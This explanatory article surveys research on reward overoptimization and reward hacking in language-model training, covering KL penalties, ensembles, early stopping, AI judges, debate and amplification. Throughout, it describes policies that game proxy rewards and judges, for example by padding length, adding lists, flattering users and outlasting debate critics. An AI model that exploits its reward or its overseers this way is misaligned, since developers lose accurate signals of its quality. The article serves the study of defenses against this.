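# Reward overoptimization defenses under AI-assisted oversight

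## Proxy rewards, overoptimization and the forms of AI-assisted oversight

Reward overoptimization is a failure of reinforcement learning in which a model keeps raising the score it trains on while its work gets worse by the standard its developers care about. The score is a *proxy reward*, an estimate of something the developers cannot compute directly. Language models are trained on such estimates because no program can measure whether a summary is good or a piece of advice is sound. The estimates have errors, and researchers try to limit the resulting damage by penalizing the model for drifting too far from its starting point, combining several estimates, and stopping training early. They developed these defenses for estimates fitted to human judgments. Many developers now take the reward from another AI system, or from people working with one, and it is an open question how much such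 rewards still require these defenses.

### From comparisons to a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) used it to train models that summarize Reddit posts. Paid labelers made more than 64,000 comparisons, each time reading a post and picking the better of two summaries. The team then trained a *reward model*, a language model altered to output a single number instead of text, to predict the labelers' picks. Finally, the team trained the summarizing model, called the *policy*, to write summaries that the reward model scores highly.

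The step from picks to scores rests on a simple assumption about choice, the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a labeler prefers A is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Only differences matter. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, points out, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

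Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with this method over human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, over human-written ones 43% of the time.

### Why training finds the errors

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how hard a policy can be trained against a reward model before its summaries get worse. They trained a range of policies against an early version of their reward model, some lightly and some very hard, and asked labelers to compare the results with the human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but harder training made them worse even as the predicted preference kept rising. With the hardest training, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices.

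Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whether they score well because they are good or because the reward model overrates something about them. Early in training, the policy can raise its score by making many real improvements. Once it has made them, more of the remaining gains come from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. A typical mistake is overrating length, which lets a policy raise its score by writing longer summaries. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, the largest policy-sized reward model ranked the shorter version higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

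In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) distinguish two effects of optimizing against a reward model. First, choosing the highest-scoring outputs partly selects for outputs that the reward model overrates by chance, so quality rises less than the score does. In their simple model of random error, this effect alone would never make quality fall. They attribute the fall mainly to a second effect, in which training moves the outputs away from the examples the reward model learned from, to where the patterns it learned no longer hold. For example, longer answers may be better among answers of ordinary length, but not among very long ones.

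Measuring overoptimization requires a second measure, the *gold reward*, that is kept out of training and treated as the truth. It can come from fresh human judgments, a larger model or, in mathematics, an answer key. *Overoptimization* is the stage of training at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. The behavior that causes it is *reward hacking*, which means earning proxy reward by exploiting the proxy's errors. Both differ from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones by the same measure, whereas an overoptimized model, as Lambert explains, does score higher, but on a flawed measure.

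Some tasks allow a *verifiable reward*, which a program computes by checking an answer against a known solution or running a test. This leaves less room for error but doesn't eliminate it. In *Lecture 9* of a course built on the textbook, Lambert notes that models also learn to exploit graders and test harnesses.

### The standard defenses

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Take the answers that the policy now writes. For each, divide its probability under the current policy by its probability under the starting model, take the logarithm, and average. Two identical models give zero, and an answer that has become a hundred times more likely contributes about 4.6. A *KL penalty* charges the policy for this movement:

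R = r − β log(current probability / starting probability),

where β sets the price. Stiennon and colleagues wanted it to stop the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep its outputs near those on which the reward model had learned. The charge falls on good and bad changes alike. Lambert describes it as the most popular way of restraining RLHF, present in most implementations as of 2026.

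*Best-of-n* applies the same pressure without training. The policy generates n answers, and the one with the highest proxy reward is kept. Experimenters like the method because it is simple and its KL divergence from the starting policy can be calculated directly from n, as log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to the way the gold reward rises and then falls as KL grows. They found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable effect, so KL figures from the two methods are not directly comparable.

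An *ensemble* combines the scores of several reward models or judges into one reward, for instance by averaging them or taking the lowest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) studied ensembles as a defense in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. If the members make different errors, an answer that exploits a quirk in one will probably not get an inflated score from the others.

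*Early stopping* means ending training before the gold reward starts to fall. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, point out that developers cannot identify the right moment to stop without true answers to check against, and that training past it can greatly reduce accuracy.

### Four sources of reward

Rewards for open-ended tasks come from four main sources, which differ in how much they rely on AI judgment. The baseline is a reward model fitted to human labels. Human labelers judge every comparison, using criteria that researchers set. The reward model stays fixed while the policy trains against it, although developers can pause training, collect labels on the policy's newer outputs and refit the reward model.

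An *AI judge* is a language model whose verdict on an answer serves as the reward. The approach grew out of *AI feedback*, which means rewards or preference labels that come from a model instead of a person. Training on AI feedback is called RLAIF, a name from Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers had a model compare pairs of responses to harmful requests and choose the one that better fitted a written principle. They then trained a reward model in the usual way on these choices and human labels for helpfulness. For harmlessness, people supplied only about ten principles and a few worked examples.

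Newer systems often skip the reward model and use the judge directly. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on a small judge's scores from 0 to 9 and held back a larger judge as the gold standard. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the Chinese language model Kimi K2 learned from comparisons it made against a rubric, a list of written criteria, while for Kimi K3 a judge writes the rubric and ranks candidate answers in a tournament. Typically, the judge's weights and instructions stay fixed while the policy trains, and humans shape the instructions, the criteria and the choice of judge.

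Much of the appeal of AI labels is their low price. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent. He also offers a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. This difference affects overoptimization because a model in training can exploit a consistent error repeatedly, which is hard to do with random errors. A judge's *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that it accepts, therefore matters a great deal in training. A rate that is low at the start may not stay low, because the answers that reach the judge keep changing.

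In *debate*, one model challenges another's answer before a judge, whose verdict determines the reward for both. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two models answer a question, then take turns making short statements to persuade a human judge. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which the paper treats as a hypothesis to test. To save human time, the paper allows for a model that learns to predict the human verdict and judges most debates.

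Kenton and colleagues use an AI judge throughout. A single policy acts as both the solver of a mathematics problem and the critic of the solution. A weaker judge reads both texts and votes eight times. If it votes to accept the solution six times, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge stays fixed while the solver and critic improve, so the evidence the judge reads changes during training. People write the judge's instructions and the rules of the game.

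*Amplification* builds a stronger overseer out of a weaker one. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person splits a hard question into smaller ones, passes these to copies of the current model and combines the replies. The model learns to reproduce the combined answer, and its improved copies help with the next round, so the overseer is supposed to improve along with the model. The person decides how to split questions and combine answers, although a second model learns to imitate those decisions and takes over most of them. In the original experiments, a hand-written program replaced the person, and the model learned by imitation instead of from a reward, though Christiano and colleagues expected important applications to use a reward.

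In a simpler arrangement, an AI assistant points out flaws or gathers evidence, and a human judge gives the label. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) calls this *rater assistance* and contrasts it with *hybridization*, in which people and an AI rate separately and a rule decides whose rating to use, for example the AI's whenever its confidence is high. A reward model trained on the resulting labels stays fixed during policy training, as in ordinary RLHF. Here, *AI-assisted oversight* covers AI feedback, debate, amplification and AI help for human judges.

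### Two gaps between the reward and what people want

Gao and colleagues distinguish two ways a trained reward can miss its target. The reward model may fail to predict what labelers would choose (the reward-label gap), and labelers may choose something other than what people want (the label-intent gap). Their example of a label-intent gap is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The evaluators rewarded the appearance of grasping, and a perfect model of their choices would have done the same.

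Ordinary management of labelers can sometimes narrow the label-intent gap. Stiennon and colleagues report that labelers in an earlier project gave high ratings to summaries that researchers thought were fairly poor. They trained their own labelers closely, and those labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers. But the researchers could judge a summary by reading the Reddit post it was based on, and they can't check harder tasks so directly. When Jain and colleagues asked online workers to check the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences using web research but no AI assistant, the workers were right 75.1% of the time.

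The label-intent gap appeared in a released product in April 2025. OpenAI had trained an update to GPT-4o partly on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model flattered people absurdly, and OpenAI withdrew it three days after release. According to Lambert's lecture, the update had done well on standard tests and trial users had preferred it. A reward model that predicted users' ratings more accurately might well have made the flattery worse.

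The old defenses don't work equally well on the reward-label gap and the label-intent gap. An ensemble helps only with the reward-label gap, since models fitted to the same mistaken labels tend to make the same mistakes. A KL penalty limits the damage from either gap but also limits improvement. Early stopping is only as good as the gold measure used to decide when to stop, and if that measure is more labels of the same kind, it won't detect the label-intent gap.

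Assisted oversight is meant mainly to narrow the gap between labels and human intent. Gao and colleagues make this point about recursive reward modeling, a relative of amplification in which trained models help people evaluate later ones. Better labels do not by themselves make a reward model fit those labels more closely. Using an AI judge directly removes that source of error, because no fitted model stands between the verdict and the reward. The reward is then only as accurate as the verdict, and the judge works under harder conditions than human labelers usually face. Labelers mostly judge answers before the policy trains on their choices, while a judge inside the training loop scores answers that training has already shaped to earn high scores from it.

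In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 human raters. They found that, with the kinds of AI assistance they tested, raters corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. Assisted labels can therefore be more accurate on average and still repeat the assistant's mistakes, which a policy could learn to exploit.

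### Three possible answers

Better oversight might make the defenses unnecessary. If so, the gold reward would stay at its peak through long training against an AI-assisted judge, even without a KL penalty, an ensemble or early stopping.

Alternatively, the existing defenses may remain necessary as they are. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) classes the scores of AI judges as proxies, like those of learned reward models. On that view, the gold reward should still rise and then fall as optimization continues, and the existing remedies should help about as much as before.

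The remaining answer is that training still needs limits, but different ones. They might restrict the length of a critic's argument or what the judge gets to read, instead of how far the policy moves from its starting point.

A single experiment can support more than one of these views. In the debate runs of Kenton and colleagues, accuracy stayed near its peak without a stopping rule, which favors the view that a defense has become unnecessary. But it stayed there only with a cap on the critic's word count. In early trials without the cap, the critic's replies kept getting longer, and it soon won almost every debate.

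## Experiments with a known gold reward

Without an answer key like the one Kenton and colleagues had for their mathematics problems, researchers must have people judge new outputs at every stage of optimization to find out when the gold reward starts to fall. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a model instead of human labelers. Their design became the usual way to study overoptimization, and much of the early evidence on the standard defenses comes from it or from close variants. That evidence is now dated, because the models were small by current standards and most of the rewards came from models fitted to preference labels, but it is still the baseline for judging whether AI-assisted oversight changes anything.

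### A model in the labelers' place

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which OpenAI had built for its early assistant InstructGPT, as the true reward. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the response with the higher gold score was always labeled as preferred, which produced 100,000 noise-free comparisons. The team used 90% of them to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose at the time. Finally, they scored the results with the gold model.

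The scores were shifted so that the starting policy averaged zero, and the gold scores were scaled to a standard deviation of one. A gold reward of 1.25 is therefore 1.25 standard deviations above the starting policy's average.

One prompt in these experiments was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters chose among the policy's answers. Out of ten answers, it chose a sponge, which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of a hundred, it chose a rambling description of a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are noisy, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

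Researchers still run experiments with a known gold reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests a newer defense with either an 8-billion-parameter reward model or OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano as the gold standard.

### The two curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so d behaves more like an ordinary distance. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold reward R followed one formula for best-of-n,

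R(d) = d(α − βd),

and another for reinforcement learning,

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

α and β are fitted to each set of runs and differ between the two methods. This β is separate from the β that sets the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, α measures how fast the gold reward rises with distance, and β measures how quickly that improvement diminishes. Gao and colleagues distinguish two effects. Chance overrating keeps α below the rate at which the proxy score rises, and the move away from the proxy's training examples accounts for most of β.

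Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, a KL of 6.25 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 1,400 samples. Using about forty times as many samples (60,000) raises the KL to about 10 nats and lowers the gold reward slightly, to 1.16.

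For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold reward is α − β log d − β. The gold reward peaks where this slope is zero, at d = exp(α/β − 1), and its value there is βd. Because α/β is in the exponent, a modest change in β moves the peak a long way. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d ≈ 4.5, about 20 nats, with a gold reward of 1.8. Lowering β to 0.3 moves it to d ≈ 10.3, more than 100 nats, with a gold reward of 3.1. The formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinite slope.

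Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the gold reward up to n = 60,000. However, they found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which is the only score a developer without a gold model can monitor.

### What moved the curves

Larger proxy reward models led to less overoptimization. With the policy and the data held fixed, β fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the proxy's parameter count grew. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single α fitted every proxy size, so a larger reward model helped only by slowing the decline in gold reward gains as optimization continued.

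More data also helped, but in a less regular pattern. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and all of them improved with more data beyond that point. Training on a set four times as large gave clearly better results, but training four times on the same set made no difference.

Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are weak evidence, and a later experiment suggests that size matters more. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), which used a language-model judge as the gold standard, the largest policy trained with reasoning judges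 declined earliest.

Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty, a standard defense against overoptimization, by training policies with penalties of different strengths and plotting the gold reward against KL. All the runs fell on the same curve, so at any given KL a penalized policy had no better gold reward than an unpenalized one. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the curve, much as early stopping would. The penalty also let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, and the team left it out of all their other experiments. They warned that this finding might depend heavily on training settings. PPO also limits how much the policy changes at each update, and they could not explain why that built-in limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

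On this evidence, a KL penalty is useful to a developer who knows roughly where the gold reward peaks, but it doesn't help find the peak.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show why a weak penalty is dangerous when the proxy has errors. The policy that best balances reward against a KL penalty with weight λ multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's score, then rescales the results to sum to one. If the proxy overrates an answer by one point, the answer gets an extra factor of exp(1/λ), which is 2.7 at λ = 1 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1. The paper also derives the highest reward any method can reach at a given KL. In tests on summarization and safety, best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO and two other training methods fell well short. This agrees with the 2022 finding that reinforcement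 learning uses far more KL than best-of-n.

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the value of refitting the reward model during training. Suppose training proceeds in k rounds, each covering a distance d/k against a proxy fitted to fresh labels, and suppose α and β stay the same. Each round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k rounds add up to

d(α − β log d + β log k).

Refitting therefore adds βd log k to the gold reward. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.4, four rounds over the distance of 4.5 would raise the gold reward from 1.8 to about 4.3. This result is calculated, not experimental, and the formula cannot hold for very large k because log k grows without limit.

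### Ensembles against independent errors

Ensembles address the proxy's errors directly instead of limiting how far the policy can exploit them. Coste and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested them in the same design with openly available models: a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 1.4 billion, and proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. They trained five copies of each proxy on identical data, varying only the random seed, which changed the order of the examples and the starting values of the layer that outputs the score. Because human labelers often disagree, the researchers ran the experiments both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels flipped.

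They tested combining the members' scores by taking the mean, the lowest score (the worst-case rule), or the mean minus λ times the variance (the uncertainty-weighted rule), where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against an answer. Suppose all five members give a sound answer 1.2, while a second answer exploits a flaw in one member and scores 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 3.0. The mean favors the flawed answer, 1.4 to 1.2. The worst-case rule gives the flawed answer 0.9, and the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 0.5 gives it 1.08, so both favor the sound one.

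In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples and 44-million-parameter proxy reward models, ensembles raised the final gold reward over a single proxy's by up to about 30% when labels were clean and 75% when some were flipped. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules for combining scores led to no overoptimization, but the plain mean did when labels were noisy. Ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five, and ensembling added to the gains from larger proxies and more data.

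Reinforcement learning was harder to defend. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious ensemble rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering gold reward. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

The cautious rules may have worked because they steered the policy away from answers that only some ensemble members overrated. When the policy trained on the mean score of members fitted to noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times, which suggests that the policy was moving toward such answers. Under the uncertainty-weighted rule, the variance grew by only about 20%.

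### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favorable conclusion about ensembles. They trained their reward models on real human preferences instead of labels from a gold model. To vary pretraining as well as fine-tuning, they pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

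The 25 reward models performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. The largest ones predicted human choices between summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. The models differed more under optimization. When two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often, including about outputs that the others rated lower, so an ensemble of them offers less protection against overoptimization.

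In the best-of-n experiments, the team measured how often a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to one from the starting policy. With the largest proxies, summaries selected by a single reward model won 85.3% of these comparisons. Averaging the scores of five models from one pretraining run raised the win rate to 87.3%, and using five from different pretraining runs raised it to 90%. In reinforcement learning, ensembles from different pretraining runs were also the least likely to overoptimize.

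Even those ensembles failed when all the members made the same mistake. In the data on helpful answers, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists, but after training against an ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the human data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. When the reward measured factual accuracy, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. The members' scores didn't diverge enough in any of these cases to discourage the behavior. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near their training data but underestimate it far away, where every member can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

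Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its mean score approaches the one that would result from training on the average of all the reward models the training procedure could produce. The remaining difference in gold reward shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of members. A large enough ensemble solves the problem if the members' errors average out to zero, because that average is then the gold reward. But if the procedure tends to produce models that overrate lists, the average overrates them too, and adding members only brings the policy closer to that error.

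### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods avoid building a reward model that the policy could exploit. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the same relation between scores and probabilities that makes weak KL penalties dangerous. If the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where β is now the weight of the KL penalty, then r equals β log(current probability / starting probability), apart from a constant for each prompt. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on people's choices.

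Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimization also occurs with these algorithms. They trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 stood in for the gold reward, comparing the policies' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL increased, it preferred the policies' summaries more often at first, then less often. Policies with weak KL penalties did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse.

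The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. The best-of-n formula, which is a quadratic in d, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The experiment therefore confirms that win rates rise and then fall as KL increases, but it doesn't show which of the two formulas is better.

Smaller models overoptimized more. The 1-billion-parameter policies began to decline almost immediately, while the largest ones trained with IPO barely declined. In 2022, Gao and colleagues had found that policy size had only a weak effect, but that larger reward models overoptimized less. A DPO policy also serves as its own reward model, so enlarging it enlarges both, which may explain the apparent conflict.

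The preference data also leave a lot undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, where the first and second have each won one comparison against the other. A policy that splits its probability evenly between those two minimizes the DPO loss, but so does a policy that always gives the third answer, which nobody has rated.

### How much optimization the data can support

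The 2022 experiments gave no rule for how far optimization can safely go with a given amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September 2026, derive one from a simplified model. Every possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all answers suits any given prompt. The developer has M comparisons and allows a KL of at most K. The average improvement in gold reward can then be no more than

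σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The two quantities inside the minimum come from separate limits. A policy that stays within K nats of its starting point cannot gain more than σ√(2K), however good its information. The second limit comes from the data, because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the data give no information about the rest. The policy can do no better than pick the best of the 2pM, and the expected maximum of m draws from a normal distribution grows only like σ√(2 log m). Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a policy that come within a constant factor of the combined limit, so no better method could change how the gain scales. The limit and this scaling also hold when the labels are noisy in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

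The KL budget should therefore grow like log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the data's information unused, while a larger one lets optimization continue after that information runs out, when it risks following the proxy's errors.

More data helps slowly because the justified KL grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million doubles the justified KL, from about 7 nats to 14, and raises the ceiling on improvement by about 41%. Lambert estimates that an AI label costs less than a hundredth as much as a human one. At that price, a developer who spent the same money on AI labels instead could add a little under 5 nats, but only if the AI labels were as accurate.

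To test the prediction, the researchers repeated the 2022 design at a larger scale. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters to label pairs of answers, then trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these labels. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n achieved with up to 8,192 samples. With the smallest proxy and clean labels, a formula based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for one based on √M and 57.1% for one based on M.

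A formula using log M without the square root did almost as well, at 99.0%, and did slightly better for the smallest proxy when the labels were noisy. With larger proxies and clean labels, the square root had a small but statistically significant advantage. The experiment establishes that returns to data diminish roughly logarithmically, but its support for the exact formula is weaker.

The limit from Aouad and colleagues, which rises with K and then goes flat, differs from the 2022 curves in what it explains as well as in the role it gives to data. It explains the early square-root rise and the point where further optimization stops raising the gold reward, but unlike the 2022 curves, it does not describe how far the gold reward falls afterwards. Aouad and colleagues also obtained a smooth fit from 600 comparisons upward, which casts doubt on the threshold near 2,000 as a general rule. Gao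 and colleagues had suspected that something about the threshold was specific to their setup.

The new rule is an incomplete guide to practice. Nobody has measured p, so the rule gives how fast a safe budget grows but not its size in nats for a real training run. The gold scores were visibly skewed for the four prompts the researchers examined, although the theory assumes a normal distribution. The researchers selected or reweighted sampled answers and never trained a policy, and all the preferences came from the gold model.

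### What a gold model cannot get wrong

In the largest selection Gao and colleagues show for the riddle about holes and water, the answer chosen from 30,000 is a pothole. The gold model scored it at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The experiment defines quality as the gold model's score, so this ranking is correct by definition, even though most people would call it a mistake.

The design therefore measures only the reward-label gap and omits the label-intent gap, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. Later versions flip some labels at random, but this does not make up for the omission, because random flips tend to cancel out as data accumulate and a bias that labelers share does not.

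A gold measure trained on the same labels as the proxy can miss errors that both have learned. Eisenstein and colleagues came closer to detecting these errors by evaluating their policies with both a larger reward model, trained on the same human preferences as the proxies, and Google's PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on those preferences. In the reinforcement learning runs, the PaLM 2 evaluation showed more reward hacking than the larger reward model did.

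The models in the 2022 study were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues expected that more capable systems might one day do so, and that the study's curves could then no longer hold.

AI-assisted oversight changes the labeler, which this design holds fixed. If researchers used an AI judge inside the training loop as the gold standard, successful training could only raise the gold reward, so they would never observe overoptimization, however bad the answers became. They need a standard separate from the judge to observe it.

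## Theoretical arguments about whether better oversight removes the problem

Debate and amplification are meant to make the overseer more capable as the policy improves, so it should learn to catch the policy's errors as they become subtler. If the overseer keeps up, a KL penalty or a stopping rule would only hold back useful training. Theorists disagree about whether the overseer can keep up.

### A critic as able as the policy

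Irving and colleagues explain debate by comparing it to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player, is good. But if a second copy of AlphaZero plays against the first from that move to the end of the game, the novice only has to count the score. Debate applies the same idea to questions in ordinary language. Each debater gains by exposing the other's errors, and both can run on the same weights, which keeps them equally strong. Irving and colleagues want equal strength because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute.

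A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. Suppose the question is how many primes are below a billion. One debater states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The debater then splits that half in the same way. After about thirty rounds, the dispute is about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

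The general result comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues model the judge as a procedure that runs in polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Without help, such a judge can settle the problems in the class P. If one model supplies an answer with evidence for the judge to check, the judge can settle problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. With a debate of polynomially many turns, the judge can settle problems in PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers believe this class is far larger. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the number of times the judge needs to consult the transcript grows only like log n, where n is the size of the problem.

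The PSPACE theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never misapplies the procedure. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and list several ways real debates could fail. Judges may cling to what they already believe. Training may also go in circles if both debaters become honest and forget how to point out lies, because a debater that starts lying again would then win. Irving and colleagues also expect developers to need other methods alongside debate, so even the people who proposed debate don't claim that it would make the standard defenses redundant.

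The one experiment in "AI safety via debate" shows how a liar can exploit a judge's consistent errors even in a debate between equally capable players. Two players argued over which digit a handwritten image showed, taking turns to reveal six pixels to a small image classifier that acted as the judge. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar chose the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The classifier's mistakes with random pixels were spread fairly widely over the digits, but the successful lies were concentrated on eights and nines.

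### An overseer rebuilt during training

In amplification, the person who sets the training targets works with copies of the model, so each improvement in the model also strengthens the overseer. If the person splits each question into five parts, the first round of training covers questions that need one split, and the second covers questions that need two. After six rounds, an answer can draw on more than 15,000 small pieces of work. The model "chases this moving target", as Christiano and colleagues put it, and the person and the copies together always stay a little ahead of it.

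Amplification should help against overoptimization because the policy never trains for long against the same overseer. Gao and colleagues calculated that refitting a reward model during training raises the gold reward, and amplification is a form of continual refitting. But their calculation assumed fresh labels from the true standard in every round, and amplification has no outside standard. A person builds each new training target mostly by combining the model's own answers, so the model learns any errors that person misses.

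The method also requires hard tasks to split into parts that are easier to solve. Christiano and colleagues argue that this is realistic, but their experiments could not test it because they used five toy problems with known ways of splitting them, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned these problems almost as quickly as it did from true answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. The experiments show that learning from a target that changes during training can be stable, but they do not test reward hacking because the model had no reward to exploit.

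### Why almost every proxy can be hacked

The main theoretical result against the claim that better oversight removes the problem applies to any proxy, whoever or whatever produces it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if some change of policy would raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. They prove that when every possible policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score, which makes it useless for training.

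A judge that ranks every answer correctly can still be hackable, whether it is a person, an AI or the judge of a debate, because policies can mix answers. Suppose a question has three possible answers. The judge and the true reward both give the worst answer 0 and the best answer 1, but the judge gives the middling answer 0.6 when its true value is 0.4. The judge still ranks all three correctly. One policy always gives the middling answer, and another gives the best and worst answers half the time each. The judge scores the first policy higher on average, 0.6 to 0.5, but the second has the higher true reward, 0.5 to 0.4. Moving from the mixture to the middling answer would therefore raise the proxy reward, which is the judge's score, and lower the true reward.

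The theorem also holds for policies that score well on the proxy, so considering only those does not help. It does not hold for a finite list of policies, where useful unhackable proxies always exist. One of the paper's examples is a robot that either cleans or skips each of three equally valuable rooms. Rewarding it for two of the rooms is safe, but rewarding it for only one is unsafe because that proxy ranks cleaning the one room above cleaning both of the others. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers must either prevent reward hacking by limiting the possible policies or the amount of optimization, or stop relying on reward optimization. KL penalties and early stopping impose such limits.

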